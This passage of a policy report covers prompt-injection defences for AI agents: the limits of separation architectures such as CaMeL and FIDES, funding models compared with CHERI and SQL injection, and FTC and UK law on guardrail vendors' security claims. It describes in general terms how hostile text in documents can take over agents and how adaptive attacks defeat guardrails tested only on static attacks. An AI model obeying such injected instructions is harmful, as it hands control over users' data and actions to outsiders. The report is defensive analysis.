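Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges is a burden. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service, and he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about policies. A policy that is too loose lets attacks through, while one that is too strict blocks legitimate work or sends users so many approval requests that they start approving everything. The agent then has no more protection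 than Progent provided in the test that approved every expansion automatically.

Separation architectures are most limited on tasks where the right plan depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues put only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks in this category, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, or about 20 of the 97 overall. Some of these tasks need only the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, but that isn't enough when the user asks the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside. FIDES blocks many of the banking tasks for this reason, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on harmless tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. A user who tells an agent to do whatever a document says gives whoever wrote the document some control over the agent, and a separation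 architecture can limit that control only by refusing part of the request or asking the user again.

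## Paying for safer architectures: public research money and adoption

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are research prototypes, and somebody has to pay to turn designs like these into products that ordinary companies can use. AI developers may do it for their own reasons. If they don't, governments can, as the British government did for a safer kind of computer chip, though after seven years that effort has produced a sound design but very few sales.

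### Why a company may invest too little

Suppose a developer can build a safer agent for £10 million. The design would save the developer £6 million, save competitors who copy it £8 million and prevent £12 million in losses for the people whose data these agents handle. The benefits would total £26 million, but the developer would lose £4 million, so it doesn't build the agent. A grant of a little over £4 million would change its decision. Economists call knowledge like this design a public good, because one company's use of it doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to stop others from using it.

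Separation architectures are easy to copy because they are mostly ideas about how to arrange components. Google DeepMind, for example, could build on Willison's two-model design for free.

The losses also fall partly on outsiders. If an assistant leaks an inbox, it harms everyone who wrote to that inbox, and most of them have no contract with the developer. CISA and the FBI made a similar complaint about ordinary software in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), saying that customers, the economy and national security suffer when companies decide not to build security in.

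Buyers add to the problem because they can't easily tell which product is more secure, as in the market for lemons. A developer therefore earns more by improving capability than by improving security.

However, large developers already fund this work. David C credits researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH with one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design, the CaMeL paper. Microsoft researchers built FIDES. Google also has more to gain than the developer in the example, because it runs the mailbox and the browser as well as the agent, so many of the victims would be its own customers. If a safer agent would save a developer £11 million instead of £6 million, the developer would build it without help, and a grant would only replace the developer's own money.

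But publishing a prototype doesn't commit a company to rebuilding its products around it. Public money is therefore more likely to make a difference after the paper appears, by paying for independent testing with adaptive attacks, free software that other developers can reuse, and work to convert existing agents to the safer design. The case for paying Google to develop another design like CaMeL is much weaker.

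### Five ways to pay

A research grant pays for salaries and equipment while the work is under way, whether or not it succeeds. Grants therefore suit problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as making a model represent instructions and data differently. But academics advance by publishing papers, so a grant may produce a prototype that nobody maintains.

A mission programme pays several teams to reach the same goal and releases the money in stages, so its manager can stop funding a team that misses a milestone. For agents, the first milestone might be to complete 60% of a set of office tasks while professional attackers fail to trigger any forbidden action, and the second might raise the figure to 75%. The attackers also need a substantial budget. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a British programme on critical systems that offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each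 defending team and £2 million to £3 million to the attacking team.

With a prize, the funder pays only for success and doesn't have to guess which team is best, but the teams carry the risk. A team that must spend £1 million for a one-in-five chance of winning needs a prize of at least £5 million to break even on average, and a small company may not be able to wait for the money. The rules also have to define success well, because a prize for the best score on a static test would probably go to a detector that adaptive attackers could beat.

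A shared test facility offers equipment or expertise that many teams need but few could afford alone. It could include simulated mailboxes, realistic tasks and a permanent group of attackers. The funder pays for most of this before seeing any results. The facility is useful even if every defence tested there fails, because buyers and researchers learn which ones to avoid.

The last option is an advance purchase commitment, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets a specification. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion in this way to persuade manufacturers to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries.

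For agents, a government might promise an extra £100 a year for each of the first 50,000 licences of a product that meets the second milestone above. A company that expected to spend £3 million on development would find it worth trying if it thought its chance of winning the whole £5 million was better than 60%. The government would pay nothing if nobody succeeded. Unlike a prize, the commitment also gives the product its first users. Its weakness is that the government has to write the specification before anyone knows what is possible, so it may have to buy a poor product or may demand so much that nobody tries.

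### How CHERI limits what code can reach

The British programme, Digital Security by Design, paid to develop CHERI, a processor design that limits which parts of memory each piece of code can access. CHERI addresses an old weakness in C and C++ programs. These programs find data using pointers, which are numbers that give locations in memory, but an ordinary processor doesn't record how much memory each pointer should be able to access.

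A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than it has set aside memory for. For example, a program might set aside 100 bytes for a visitor's name, and the visitor sends 150. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the program writes the last 50 bytes over whatever comes next in memory. That might be the address of the next code to run, which would let the visitor choose what the program does. David C compares buffer overflows to SQL injection because in both the computer ends up treating data as instructions.

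CHERI replaces each pointer with a "capability", which contains a location and the limits within which the program may use it. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in Arm's Morello, a prototype processor. Each capability uses 64 bits for the location, 64 for the limits and other details, and one to mark it as valid. The hardware checks every use of memory, so an attempt to write a 101st byte into a 100-byte space fails. A program can narrow a capability's limits but can't widen them, and tampering with a capability makes it invalid.

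Limits alone don't stop a program from using memory it has released after that memory has been reused for something else. CHERI systems can prevent this by not reusing released memory until they have found and cancelled the old capabilities that point to it, a process called revocation.

CHERI and separation architectures both rely on deterministic checks that hold even when another component misbehaves. Adopting either one also requires an industry to replace a design that works well apart from its security. However, CHERI would not stop a prompt injection, because a hijacked agent's call to its mail tool is a legitimate instruction to a working program.

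### What Digital Security by Design paid for

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began supporting CHERI research at the University of Cambridge in 2010. Britain launched Digital Security by Design in 2019 to bring the results closer to market. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), written by the consultancy RSM for UKRI, the UK government's main research funder, explains why companies had not done this themselves. Chip makers won't build hardware that has no software, programmers won't write software for hardware that doesn't exist, and few customers know enough about the risk to ask for either.

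The programme paid Arm to develop Morello and paid universities and companies to write software for it. It also provided £13 million for companies that tried the technology in areas such as online shopping, cars and gas supply. Digital Catapult's *Digital Security by Design programme case study* describes a scheme that gave small companies prototype boards and advice, plus £15,000 each for those that qualified. The scheme reached 51 firms. In October 2019, Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, said Morello would be available from 2021, but Arm shipped the first boards to industrial partners in January 2022, according to Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022).

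UKRI's *Digital security by design* puts public funding for the programme at £83.5 million by the time it ended in 2025, including £13.5 million added after the launch, and industry investment at £270 million. The industry figure includes "aligned" investment, mostly by large companies such as Google and Microsoft, in related research outside the funded projects. In an earlier count by RSM, this made up nearly £132 million of the £238 million identified by July 2025. The companies might have spent much of that anyway, but RSM couldn't estimate how much because it had no suitable group of unfunded projects for comparison.

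### How much safer CHERI makes software

The UK government cites research by Google and Microsoft in which 70% of vulnerabilities were memory-safety bugs, the kind CHERI addresses. UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers* claims more than this research supports when it describes CHERI as technology that "blocks up to 70% of the most common cyberattacks". The 70% is a share of vulnerabilities, not of attacks, and many attacks, such as phishing, don't need a memory bug. RSM's report is inconsistent about CHERI's effect, saying in one place that it can mitigate 70% of known memory-safety vulnerabilities and repeating a claim of 100% in another.

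In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) assessed every memory-safety vulnerability reported to Microsoft in 2019. They concluded that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. If 70% of all vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs, that is about 47% of the total (0.70 × 2/3).

Li and colleagues studied 439 vulnerabilities of all kinds in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and a flaw there can give an attacker control of the whole machine. At least two people examined each vulnerability and judged whether CHERI would have blocked it. For a subset in device drivers, the researchers also compared CHERI with Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory bugs but requires programmers to rewrite their code.

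| Vulnerabilities | CHERI without revocation | CHERI with revocation | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 439 | 35% | 61% | Not compared |
| Device drivers only | 38% | 70% | 84% |

The lower CHERI figures are more realistic for now, because the CHERI version of FreeBSD's kernel has no revocation and Li and colleagues aren't sure a practical method exists. But CHERI needs far less work than Rust. Converting the FreeBSD kernel to use capabilities throughout took seven months, and drivers often needed only a couple of lines changed.

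Both studies estimate how CHERI would have affected known bugs, and neither measured attacks on real users. RSM found no effect on the number of cyberattacks by mid-2025, because no product based on the technology was in use.

### Why so few companies have adopted it

The original plan relied on Arm, whose designs are in almost every mobile phone. If Arm had added CHERI to a standard design and a major operating system had supported it, the technology would have reached a huge market. RSM considers this unlikely in the medium term. Programmers would have to update too much code, and CHERI would compete for space on the chip with features that customers request. Projects in the programme had to change less than 0.1% of their application code, but at that rate a codebase the size of Linux, which has 40 million lines, could still need changes to up to 40,000 of them, and every change needs testing.

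Sources disagree about Arm's position on CHERI. Jon Peddie Research's *Codasip bets the company on secure compute* describes CHERI as a niche bet for which Arm "could find no commercial argument". RSM reports that Arm remains interested and is keeping its own related technology compatible.

The more promising market is microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors inside sensors, vehicles and medical devices. Microsoft developed a version of CHERI for them, called CHERIoT, without money from the programme and published it in September 2022. The programme then paid for test boards based on it. By July 2025, three companies had announced CHERI processors for release that year, but none was available yet.

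One of the three, SCI Semiconductor, had working chips from the factory by March 2026, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), whose author co-founded the company. In September, Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reported that the company had orders worth more than £2 million. The trade body's own *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most adoption was still in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots, and listed limited commercial demand among the barriers.

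The programme created 405 jobs against a target of 100, but missed its target of having 200 companies evaluate Morello favourably. It may still lead to wider adoption, because chips take years to reach the market and the first ones have only just arrived. So far, though, nearly all the public money has funded the supply of the technology, with little spent on giving customers a reason to buy it. RSM notes that many consumers worry about cybersecurity but few will pay extra for it.

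The government has recognised this problem and, in a policy paper quoted by the University of Cambridge, promised to encourage demand for CHERI as well as supply. But the next large sum, up to £21 million, again went to suppliers. UKRI awarded almost £15 million to three organisations developing CHERI hardware and £6.1 million to five projects on software and tools. RSM suggested that the government could also create demand by setting standards for memory safety and accepting CHERI as a way to meet its security rules for purchases.

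### How long a free fix took to spread

Defences against prompt injection don't need new chips, so they could spread much faster than CHERI. But websites took many years to adopt a software fix for SQL injection, even though it was free and effective.

eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) dates the first published description of SQL injection to an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day 1998. MySQL, a widely used free database, introduced parameterised queries in 2004. CISA and the FBI note that by 2007 others were already calling the flaw "unforgivable". Yet criminals were only then learning to exploit it on a large scale, and David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010, when few of the many websites that relied on SQL had protected themselves. That was 12 years after the first description and six years after MySQL's fix.

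Further research would have done little to shorten those six years. A programmer who pasted a visitor's text into a query got a page that worked, and nothing went wrong until somebody attacked it. Fixing an old site also meant finding and changing every unsafe query. David C says that a decade of break-ins led to better defaults. CISA and the FBI recommend giving programmers libraries that use the secure method automatically, so that safety doesn't depend on every programmer remembering it.

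SQL injection hasn't disappeared. In 2023 criminals exploited it in a file-transfer product to attack thousands of organisations. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third a year earlier, whereas David C describes it as rarely seen in websites. Both can be right, because MITRE's list reflects newly reported flaws in all kinds of software and doesn't show what share of websites is vulnerable.

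Separation architectures will probably spread less easily than parameterised queries, which have almost no downside for a website. They make systems less useful, and developers have to write policies and label data. Funders could reduce that work by paying the maintainers of popular agent-building software to include tool rules and data labels that are on by default. This would cost far less than designing a processor, and developers would get some protection without having to study the problem.

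### Who funds defences now

Public funders mostly address prompt injection through broader programmes. DARPA's GARD programme, launched in 2019, developed defences against inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems, with much of the work on images. Its current SABER programme concerns AI on the battlefield. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER contract for methods of assessing weaknesses in military AI systems. Such assessments can reveal which systems need protection, but they don't produce a safer architecture.

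Other American support is more general. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and resistance to adversarial attacks, but did not specify a budget. In 2023 the National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems, partly with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025, including work on adversarial attacks. The EU has funded ELSA, a research network on secure and safe AI, since 2022.

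The UK AI Security Institute works on the problem more directly through testing, and helped build the injection benchmark on which Anthropic reported its results for Opus 5. Its main research fund, the Alignment Project, started in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The fund mainly supports research on keeping advanced AI systems acting as their developers intend, which is a different problem from stopping them from obeying an outsider's instructions in an email.

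The largest relevant sums come from ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme now aims to use teams of AI agents to verify critical systems mathematically. The programme pays for both defending and attacking teams. This work could indirectly help separation architectures, whose guarantees depend on ordinary software, such as CaMeL's interpreter, having no bugs. But verification can't determine which data that software should trust.

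The best match is ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate, negotiate and check one another's work securely. An agent that negotiates with a stranger's agent has to read the stranger's text, so it is constantly exposed to indirect injection. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million, lasting three to 18 months, for research meant to turn "empirical security into provable guarantees". Another part of the programme pays for open-source agents and reusable components, closer to the help that website programmers lacked in 2004.

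Scaling Trust also combines several of the funding methods described above. Besides grants, it has a prize pool of several million pounds and up to £10 million for the Arena, a shared test facility where teams will compete. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027, so the competitions have produced no results yet. If the organisers let attackers study each defence and revise their attacks, the Arena could be a much tougher test of separation architectures than Narisetty and colleagues' attack on Progent.

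## When a security claim breaks consumer-protection law

A vendor gains little from building a safer agent or paying for an adaptive test if a competitor can just advertise near-perfect protection. Consumer-protection law lets governments challenge such advertisements. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. The rule against deception requires sellers to tell the truth about a product and have evidence for their claims, but it doesn't require the product to be secure. When the FTC announced one such case in 2025, Christopher Mufarrige, who heads its consumer-protection bureau, said that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers. This is much the same problem as Akerlof's market for lemons.

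### What counts as deception

The FTC (1983) explained its test in a policy statement that its officials still cite. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The seller says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead a customer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the customer buys or does.

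The FTC doesn't have to show that any customer believed the claim or that the seller meant to deceive. A vendor that sincerely trusts a weak test can therefore break the law.

The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it gives a reasonable customer. If reasonable customers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. An accurate explanation in small print may not correct a misleading headline. But a seller isn't responsible for absurd misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond, so it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

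Materiality is rarely hard to show. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, because a company wouldn't advertise something it thought customers didn't care about. It usually presumes the same of claims about safety or how well a product works. These include claims about the share of attacks a guardrail stops, which is the main reason to buy one.

The FTC generally ignores vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because customers don't take it seriously. According to *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases* (Atleson, 2025), a general promise that software will make staff more productive may be puffery, but if the seller promises a specific improvement, the FTC may ask for proof. The FTC also considers context. It once refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in an advertisement for a television antenna, because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerations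 more believable.

The table applies these rules to phrases that a guardrail vendor might use.

| Phrase | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "World-class AI security" | Puffery on its own, but risky beside factual claims |
| "Stops prompt injection" | A factual claim, which a single successful attack could disprove |
| "Blocks 99% of prompt injections" | A factual claim that needs evidence for the number |
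| "Tests prove that it works" | A claim about the product and also about the vendor's evidence |

Even the first phrase carries some legal risk. Atleson mentions a 2024 case against NGL Labs that involved the company's claim to have "world class AI content moderation".

### Evidence before the claim

Substantiation is the evidence a seller must already have when it makes a factual claim about a product. The FTC (1984) reasons that any objective claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, so a seller without one deceives customers about having that basis. If a vendor advertises a 99% block rate in January without having tested its product, it breaks the law even if a sound test in June confirms the figure. The FTC can consider the later test when deciding whether to sue and how strict an order to seek, and it would often choose not to sue such a vendor.

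If an advertisement mentions tests, the seller must have tests at least as good as the advertisement suggests. If it doesn't, the FTC decides how much evidence the seller needs by weighing the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and the amount of evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

A false claim about a guardrail on an agent that can move money could do a lot of damage, which is a reason to demand strong evidence. A skilled adaptive test is expensive for a start-up, which is a reason to demand less, though a weaker one if the vendor sells to hundreds of customers. Expert opinion may matter most, but it is still developing. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for evidence about AI performance are not yet settled.

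### Five cases about detection and security

The FTC has challenged several products that, like guardrails, detect something or promise security. The five companies below all settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right.

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of text. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado did no training of its own and used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and published free online with their test results. The students had trained it only on abstracts of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

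Workado's 98.3% figure was the model's accuracy on academic text. On other text, which most of Workado's customers wanted to check, the students' best result was 74.5% accuracy, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. The FTC's announcement describes the 53.2% figure as the tool's accuracy, but it is a detection rate. Accuracy also counts human writing that the tool correctly passes, so it can be higher. In a test with equal amounts of AI and human text, a tool that caught 53.2% of the AI text and correctly passed 95.8% of the human text would be 74.5% accurate.

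The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its tools detect AI content unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The company also had to email its customers about the settlement. It paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Evolv sells walk-through scanners meant to find weapons without making people empty their pockets. More than 800 American schools had them. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone used to stab a student. School officials then made the scanners more sensitive, which led to a false-alarm rate of 50%. Guardrail detectors also raise more false alarms when they are made more sensitive, so a vendor that advertised its detection rate at a strict setting and its false-alarm rate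 at a lax one would risk a similar complaint.

The FTC also objected to how Evolv described its evidence. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the complaint, which alleged that Evolv promoted a sports-security centre's report as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its tests or its scanners' performance, and lets some schools cancel their contracts.

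IntelliVision sold facial-recognition software to companies that built it into products such as home alarms. It claimed that its technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". This is much like a claim about prompt injection, because both concern deliberate attempts to deceive the software. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* that the company's tests were not sufficient to support such an unqualified claim. It did not allege that anyone had fooled the system. Nor did it explain what tests would have been sufficient, which is what a guardrail vendor most needs to know. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* quotes the January 2025 order, which bars claims about the software's effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias without competent support.

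An FTC exhibit shows that GoDaddy, which hosts websites, promised that its security team was at work around the clock to monitor and block suspicious activity. The same exhibit shows it advertising "award-winning security", which might pass for puffery on its own. The FTC alleged that GoDaddy failed to monitor for threats and didn't use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Brings Enforcement Action Against GoDaddy for Cybersecurity Failures*, the company suffered several breaches between 2019 and 2022. GoDaddy had to hire an independent assessor to review its security at the start and then every two years.

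Zoom told users that it protected their video calls with end-to-end encryption, which only the people on a call can unlock. The FTC alleged that Zoom itself kept keys that could unlock meetings, and that it partly used weaker encryption than it had promised. The final order required Zoom to set up a security programme, check software updates for flaws before releasing them and get an assessment every two years, according to *FTC Gives Final Approval to Settlement with Zoom* by the security blogger Dissent (2021).

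The cases against GoDaddy and Zoom were easier to prove than a case about a guardrail's success rate would be. An investigator can check who holds an encryption key, but that rate depends on how hard attackers try. Claims about a separation architecture may also be easier for the FTC to challenge. If a vendor says that hostile text can never reach the model that plans its agent's actions, an investigator can check by reading the code.

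### Are guardrail buyers consumers?

The FTC also protects businesses when they are customers, so consumer-protection law can apply to guardrail vendors even though they sell to organisations, many of which have their own security staff. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted 13 FTC cases since 2024 about AI washing, which means overstating what an AI product does or how much AI it uses. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Evolv's customers included public school systems, so the city council in the earlier example would not be excluded either.

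The latest case in that count, from May 2026, was against CMG Media and two smaller marketing companies. They sold small businesses an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to listen to conversations through smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to conversations and consisted of email lists resold at a large markup. It also accused the two smaller companies of supplying CMG with the misleading sales material. A guardrail developer could likewise be liable for giving resellers a false brochure to hand to customers.

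The FTC is less likely to help large companies. Atleson, who led its case against Evolv before he joined DLA Piper, says the agency has tended to focus on harm to small and medium-sized businesses, because big ones can presumably protect themselves. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, says the same standards apply when the buyer is a sophisticated business. But the FTC's 1983 policy interprets a claim according to what its audience knows, so a slogan that would mislead the owner of a dental practice might not mislead a bank's head of security.

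None of the cases these lawyers describe concerns a claim about prompt injection, and there appears to have been no such case so far. The first would have to rely on analogies with products like Workado's and IntelliVision's.

### "Blocks 99% of prompt injections"

Suppose a vendor advertises that its guardrail "blocks 99% of prompt injections". The vendor's evidence is a static test in which the guardrail blocked 1,980 of 2,000 attacks from a published list.

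The test included enough attacks, but they came from a list, and real attackers can change their methods. If the 2,000 attacks had been a random sample of the attacks customers face, the vendor could be 95% confident that the true rate was between about 98.5% and 99.4%. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* advises that a test should fit the specific claim, and that typical customers should be able to expect the advertised result under normal conditions.

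How well the guardrail works under normal conditions depends on how many attackers adapt. Suppose it blocks 99% of copied attacks but only 10% of those adapted to get past it. If a tenth of the attacks on a customer are adapted, the guardrail blocks 90.1% (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 10%) and lets through almost ten times as many as the advertisement suggests. If half are adapted, it blocks only 54.5%.

The FTC would probably start from its Workado case. Workado's 98.3% figure came from a real test, but the test used academic text and Workado sold the tool for general use. The guardrail vendor likewise tested against old attacks and advertises the result as if it covered all attacks. A reasonable buyer could easily think that "prompt injections" includes new ones, and the vendor would be liable for that reading even if other buyers took the number as a benchmark score.

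The guardrail vendor has one advantage over Workado, because a published result contradicted Workado's advertisement, while the guardrail may never have had an adaptive test. But this defence fails if the vendor has merely repackaged an open detector that researchers have already broken, such as PromptGuard. Workado was in a similar position, since the FTC's complaint says the low figure came from the students, who had posted it online. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, instead attributed the figure to "internal testing".

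But the vendor has a serious defence. Its customers are mostly security professionals, who may know that no filter stops every determined attacker. Most of the injections that researchers have found on the web are fixed strings, so a static test could reflect normal conditions better than a contest with hundreds of skilled attackers. The vendor can also argue that there is no "true" rate for it to misstate, because there is no agreed adaptive test and results vary with the attackers.

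The FTC has the better argument against the advertisement as written. The vendor could have limited its claim to published attacks but chose not to. IntelliVision's customers were also technically capable companies, and the FTC still objected to its unqualified claim. The vendor's argument about normal conditions depends on evidence of what those conditions are. Its defence would be much stronger if its customers' logs showed that nearly all the attacks they received were copies of known ones. But logs record only the attacks that somebody noticed, and those are more likely to be familiar.

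### A claim the vendor could support

The vendor could replace its slogan with a description of what it tested. The version below uses invented results:

> In October 2026, an outside laboratory we paid tested version 4.2 at its default setting. Version 4.2 blocked 1,980 of 2,000 published prompt injections and wrongly blocked 12 of 10,000 ordinary business emails. Testers who knew how the product works and could revise their attacks got past it in 62 of 100 scenarios, with up to 100 attempts at each. We recommend limiting what your agent can do in case an attack gets through.

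The vendor discloses in the advertisement that it paid the laboratory, because the FTC objected to Evolv calling its test independent. All the results come from one version at one setting. The failures must be as easy to see as the successes, so a banner that says "99%" with the rest in a footnote would be little better than the original.

A vendor that can't afford an adaptive test could report only the results for published attacks and harmless emails, and add that nobody has tested the product against attackers who adapt. This disclosure would be less informative but still honest.

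The vendor needs its evidence on file before the advertisement appears. The Workado order binds only Workado, but it contains a useful list of records to keep, including the reasons for the test method, the sources of the test data, the steps taken to avoid overlap between training and test data, and the reasons the test data suit the product's expected use. Overlap is a particular risk for guardrails, because vendors may train a detector on the same public lists of attacks that they use to test it. A detector that had memorised all 2,000 attacks would get a perfect score and might still miss a reworded one.

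This kind of enforcement applies only to claims that vendors choose to make. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tool to independent testing, and one of them also wanted the company to publish the tool's effectiveness. The FTC declined, saying the order already gave consumers substantial protection. A guardrail vendor that fears prosecution can therefore stop quoting a number and advertise "world-class AI security" instead. Buyers would see one less misleading claim but would know no more about the product.

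### What the FTC can make a vendor do

Most of these cases end in a consent order, a binding settlement in which the company accepts the FTC's terms, usually without admitting fault. The FTC publishes the draft for 30 days of public comment and then decides whether to make it final. Workado's order lasts 20 years and requires a compliance report after one year and in each of the next three.

A company usually pays no fine for a first deception. Penalties start when it breaks a final order, and in 2025 they were up to $53,088 per violation. A vendor that made an extra $2 million from a false claim and then settled on Workado's terms would keep the money, as long as it didn't repeat the offence.

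For many years, the FTC recovered customers' losses by suing under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows courts to issue permanent injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section covers only orders to stop present or future violations, so the FTC can't use it to get money back for past ones.

The settlement with Evolv shows how tightly that decision limits the FTC. Some schools could cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023 and stop paying, but Evolv didn't have to refund what they had already paid. One commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought even this went beyond the FTC's power. Ferguson supported it because it only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts in the future, but he said it was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority.

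The FTC can still seek refunds by a longer route. As DLA Piper explains, it must first win a final order in its own administrative process and then file a second case in federal court. There, the FTC Act also requires it to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to show about a vendor that honestly believed its static test. Companies sometimes agree to pay anyway to end a case. CMG and its two partners, for example, agreed to pay a total of $930,000.

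An order to pay is also worth little if the company has no money. Air AI sold small businesses "conversational AI" that it said could replace their customer-service staff and earn them large sums. CFO Dive reports that Air AI's 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment. The FTC suspended most of it because the company and its owners couldn't pay, so they will pay only $50,000. Customers lost about $19 million and will get back roughly a quarter of a cent per dollar. A guardrail start-up could easily be in the same position. The large security companies that bought such start-ups could afford refunds, but they can also afford to fight through two cases.

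Customers may stay with a vendor after it settles. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that schools and stadiums remained satisfied with the scanners. They may have found them useful even though Evolv had oversold them, or they may have had no better alternative.

An order stops the company from repeating the claim and shows competitors where the limits are. How much it deters them depends on their chance of getting caught. That chance is low, since the FTC has brought about 13 cases over AI products of all kinds in two and a half years.

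### Will the FTC keep bringing these cases?

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review existing orders and, where appropriate, try to change or cancel any that did.

The FTC used this instruction to reopen its case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. In 2024, the FTC had accused Rytr of giving its users the means to post fake reviews, and the company had accepted an order to stop offering the service. The FTC cancelled the order in December 2025. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the FTC did so because the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote anything deceptive itself, that its product was inherently deceptive or that it had reason to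 know its users would break the law.

The FTC still pursues false claims about what a product can do. It made the Workado order final a month after the Action Plan appeared, and it announced the CMG and Air AI settlements in 2026. The commissioners voted unanimously, with one minor exception, in the four recent cases that Atleson examined, including Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado. A case about a false "99%" claim would therefore fit the FTC's current approach. A case brought only because attackers could hijack a company's agent would be harder, since it would resemble the theory the FTC abandoned in Rytr.

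On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. As Inside Privacy (2026) explains, it mainly concerns companies that steer a model's answers towards undisclosed aims, even to comply with state laws. It has little to do with security, but one of its distinctions could apply to guardrails. According to DiResta, the FTC doesn't regard wrong answers as deceptive in themselves, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely they are. Likewise, a vendor may deceive customers if it understates how often its guardrail misses attacks, even though a missed attack isn't itself deceptive. Public comments closed on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal on 19 August.

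### British and European law

Britain punishes first offences more heavily, but mainly when the customers are individuals. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority to fine a company, without going to court, up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. Businesses that buy guardrails have to rely on other laws.

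Britain's Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 make it a crime to mislead other businesses in advertising. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, although a company has a defence if the fault was outside its control and it took all reasonable precautions. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business buyer can also sue a seller whose false statement persuaded it to sign a contract. The seller must pay damages unless it can prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A court would have to decide whether a static test provides reasonable grounds, much as the FTC would in a substantiation case. The British advertising code also requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims, including those aimed at businesses, before publishing them, but the industry body that applies the code cannot impose fines.

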